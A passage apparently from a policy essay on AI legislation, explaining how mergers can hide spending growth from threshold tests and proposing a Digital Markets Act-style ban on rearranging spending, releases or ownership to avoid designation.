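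A merger can also hide growth. Suppose the laboratory joined a group whose other AI research cost a steady $500 million a year. The group's spending would rise from $550 million to $850 million, or about 1.5-fold, and stay below the $1 billion size threshold. Combining affiliates' spending makes it harder to escape a size test but easier to escape a growth test. A law that used both should therefore apply the size test to the whole group and the growth test to each laboratory within it.

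Developers will find other ways to avoid classification that no drafter has thought of. The Digital Markets Act addresses this by prohibiting companies from splitting up their services by any method to stay under its thresholds. An AI law could likewise prohibit developers from rearranging their spending, releases or ownership to stay under its thresholds, and let the authority designate any that did. Their purpose would often be difficult to prove, since companies also prepay for chips, delay models and merge for ordinary business reasons.
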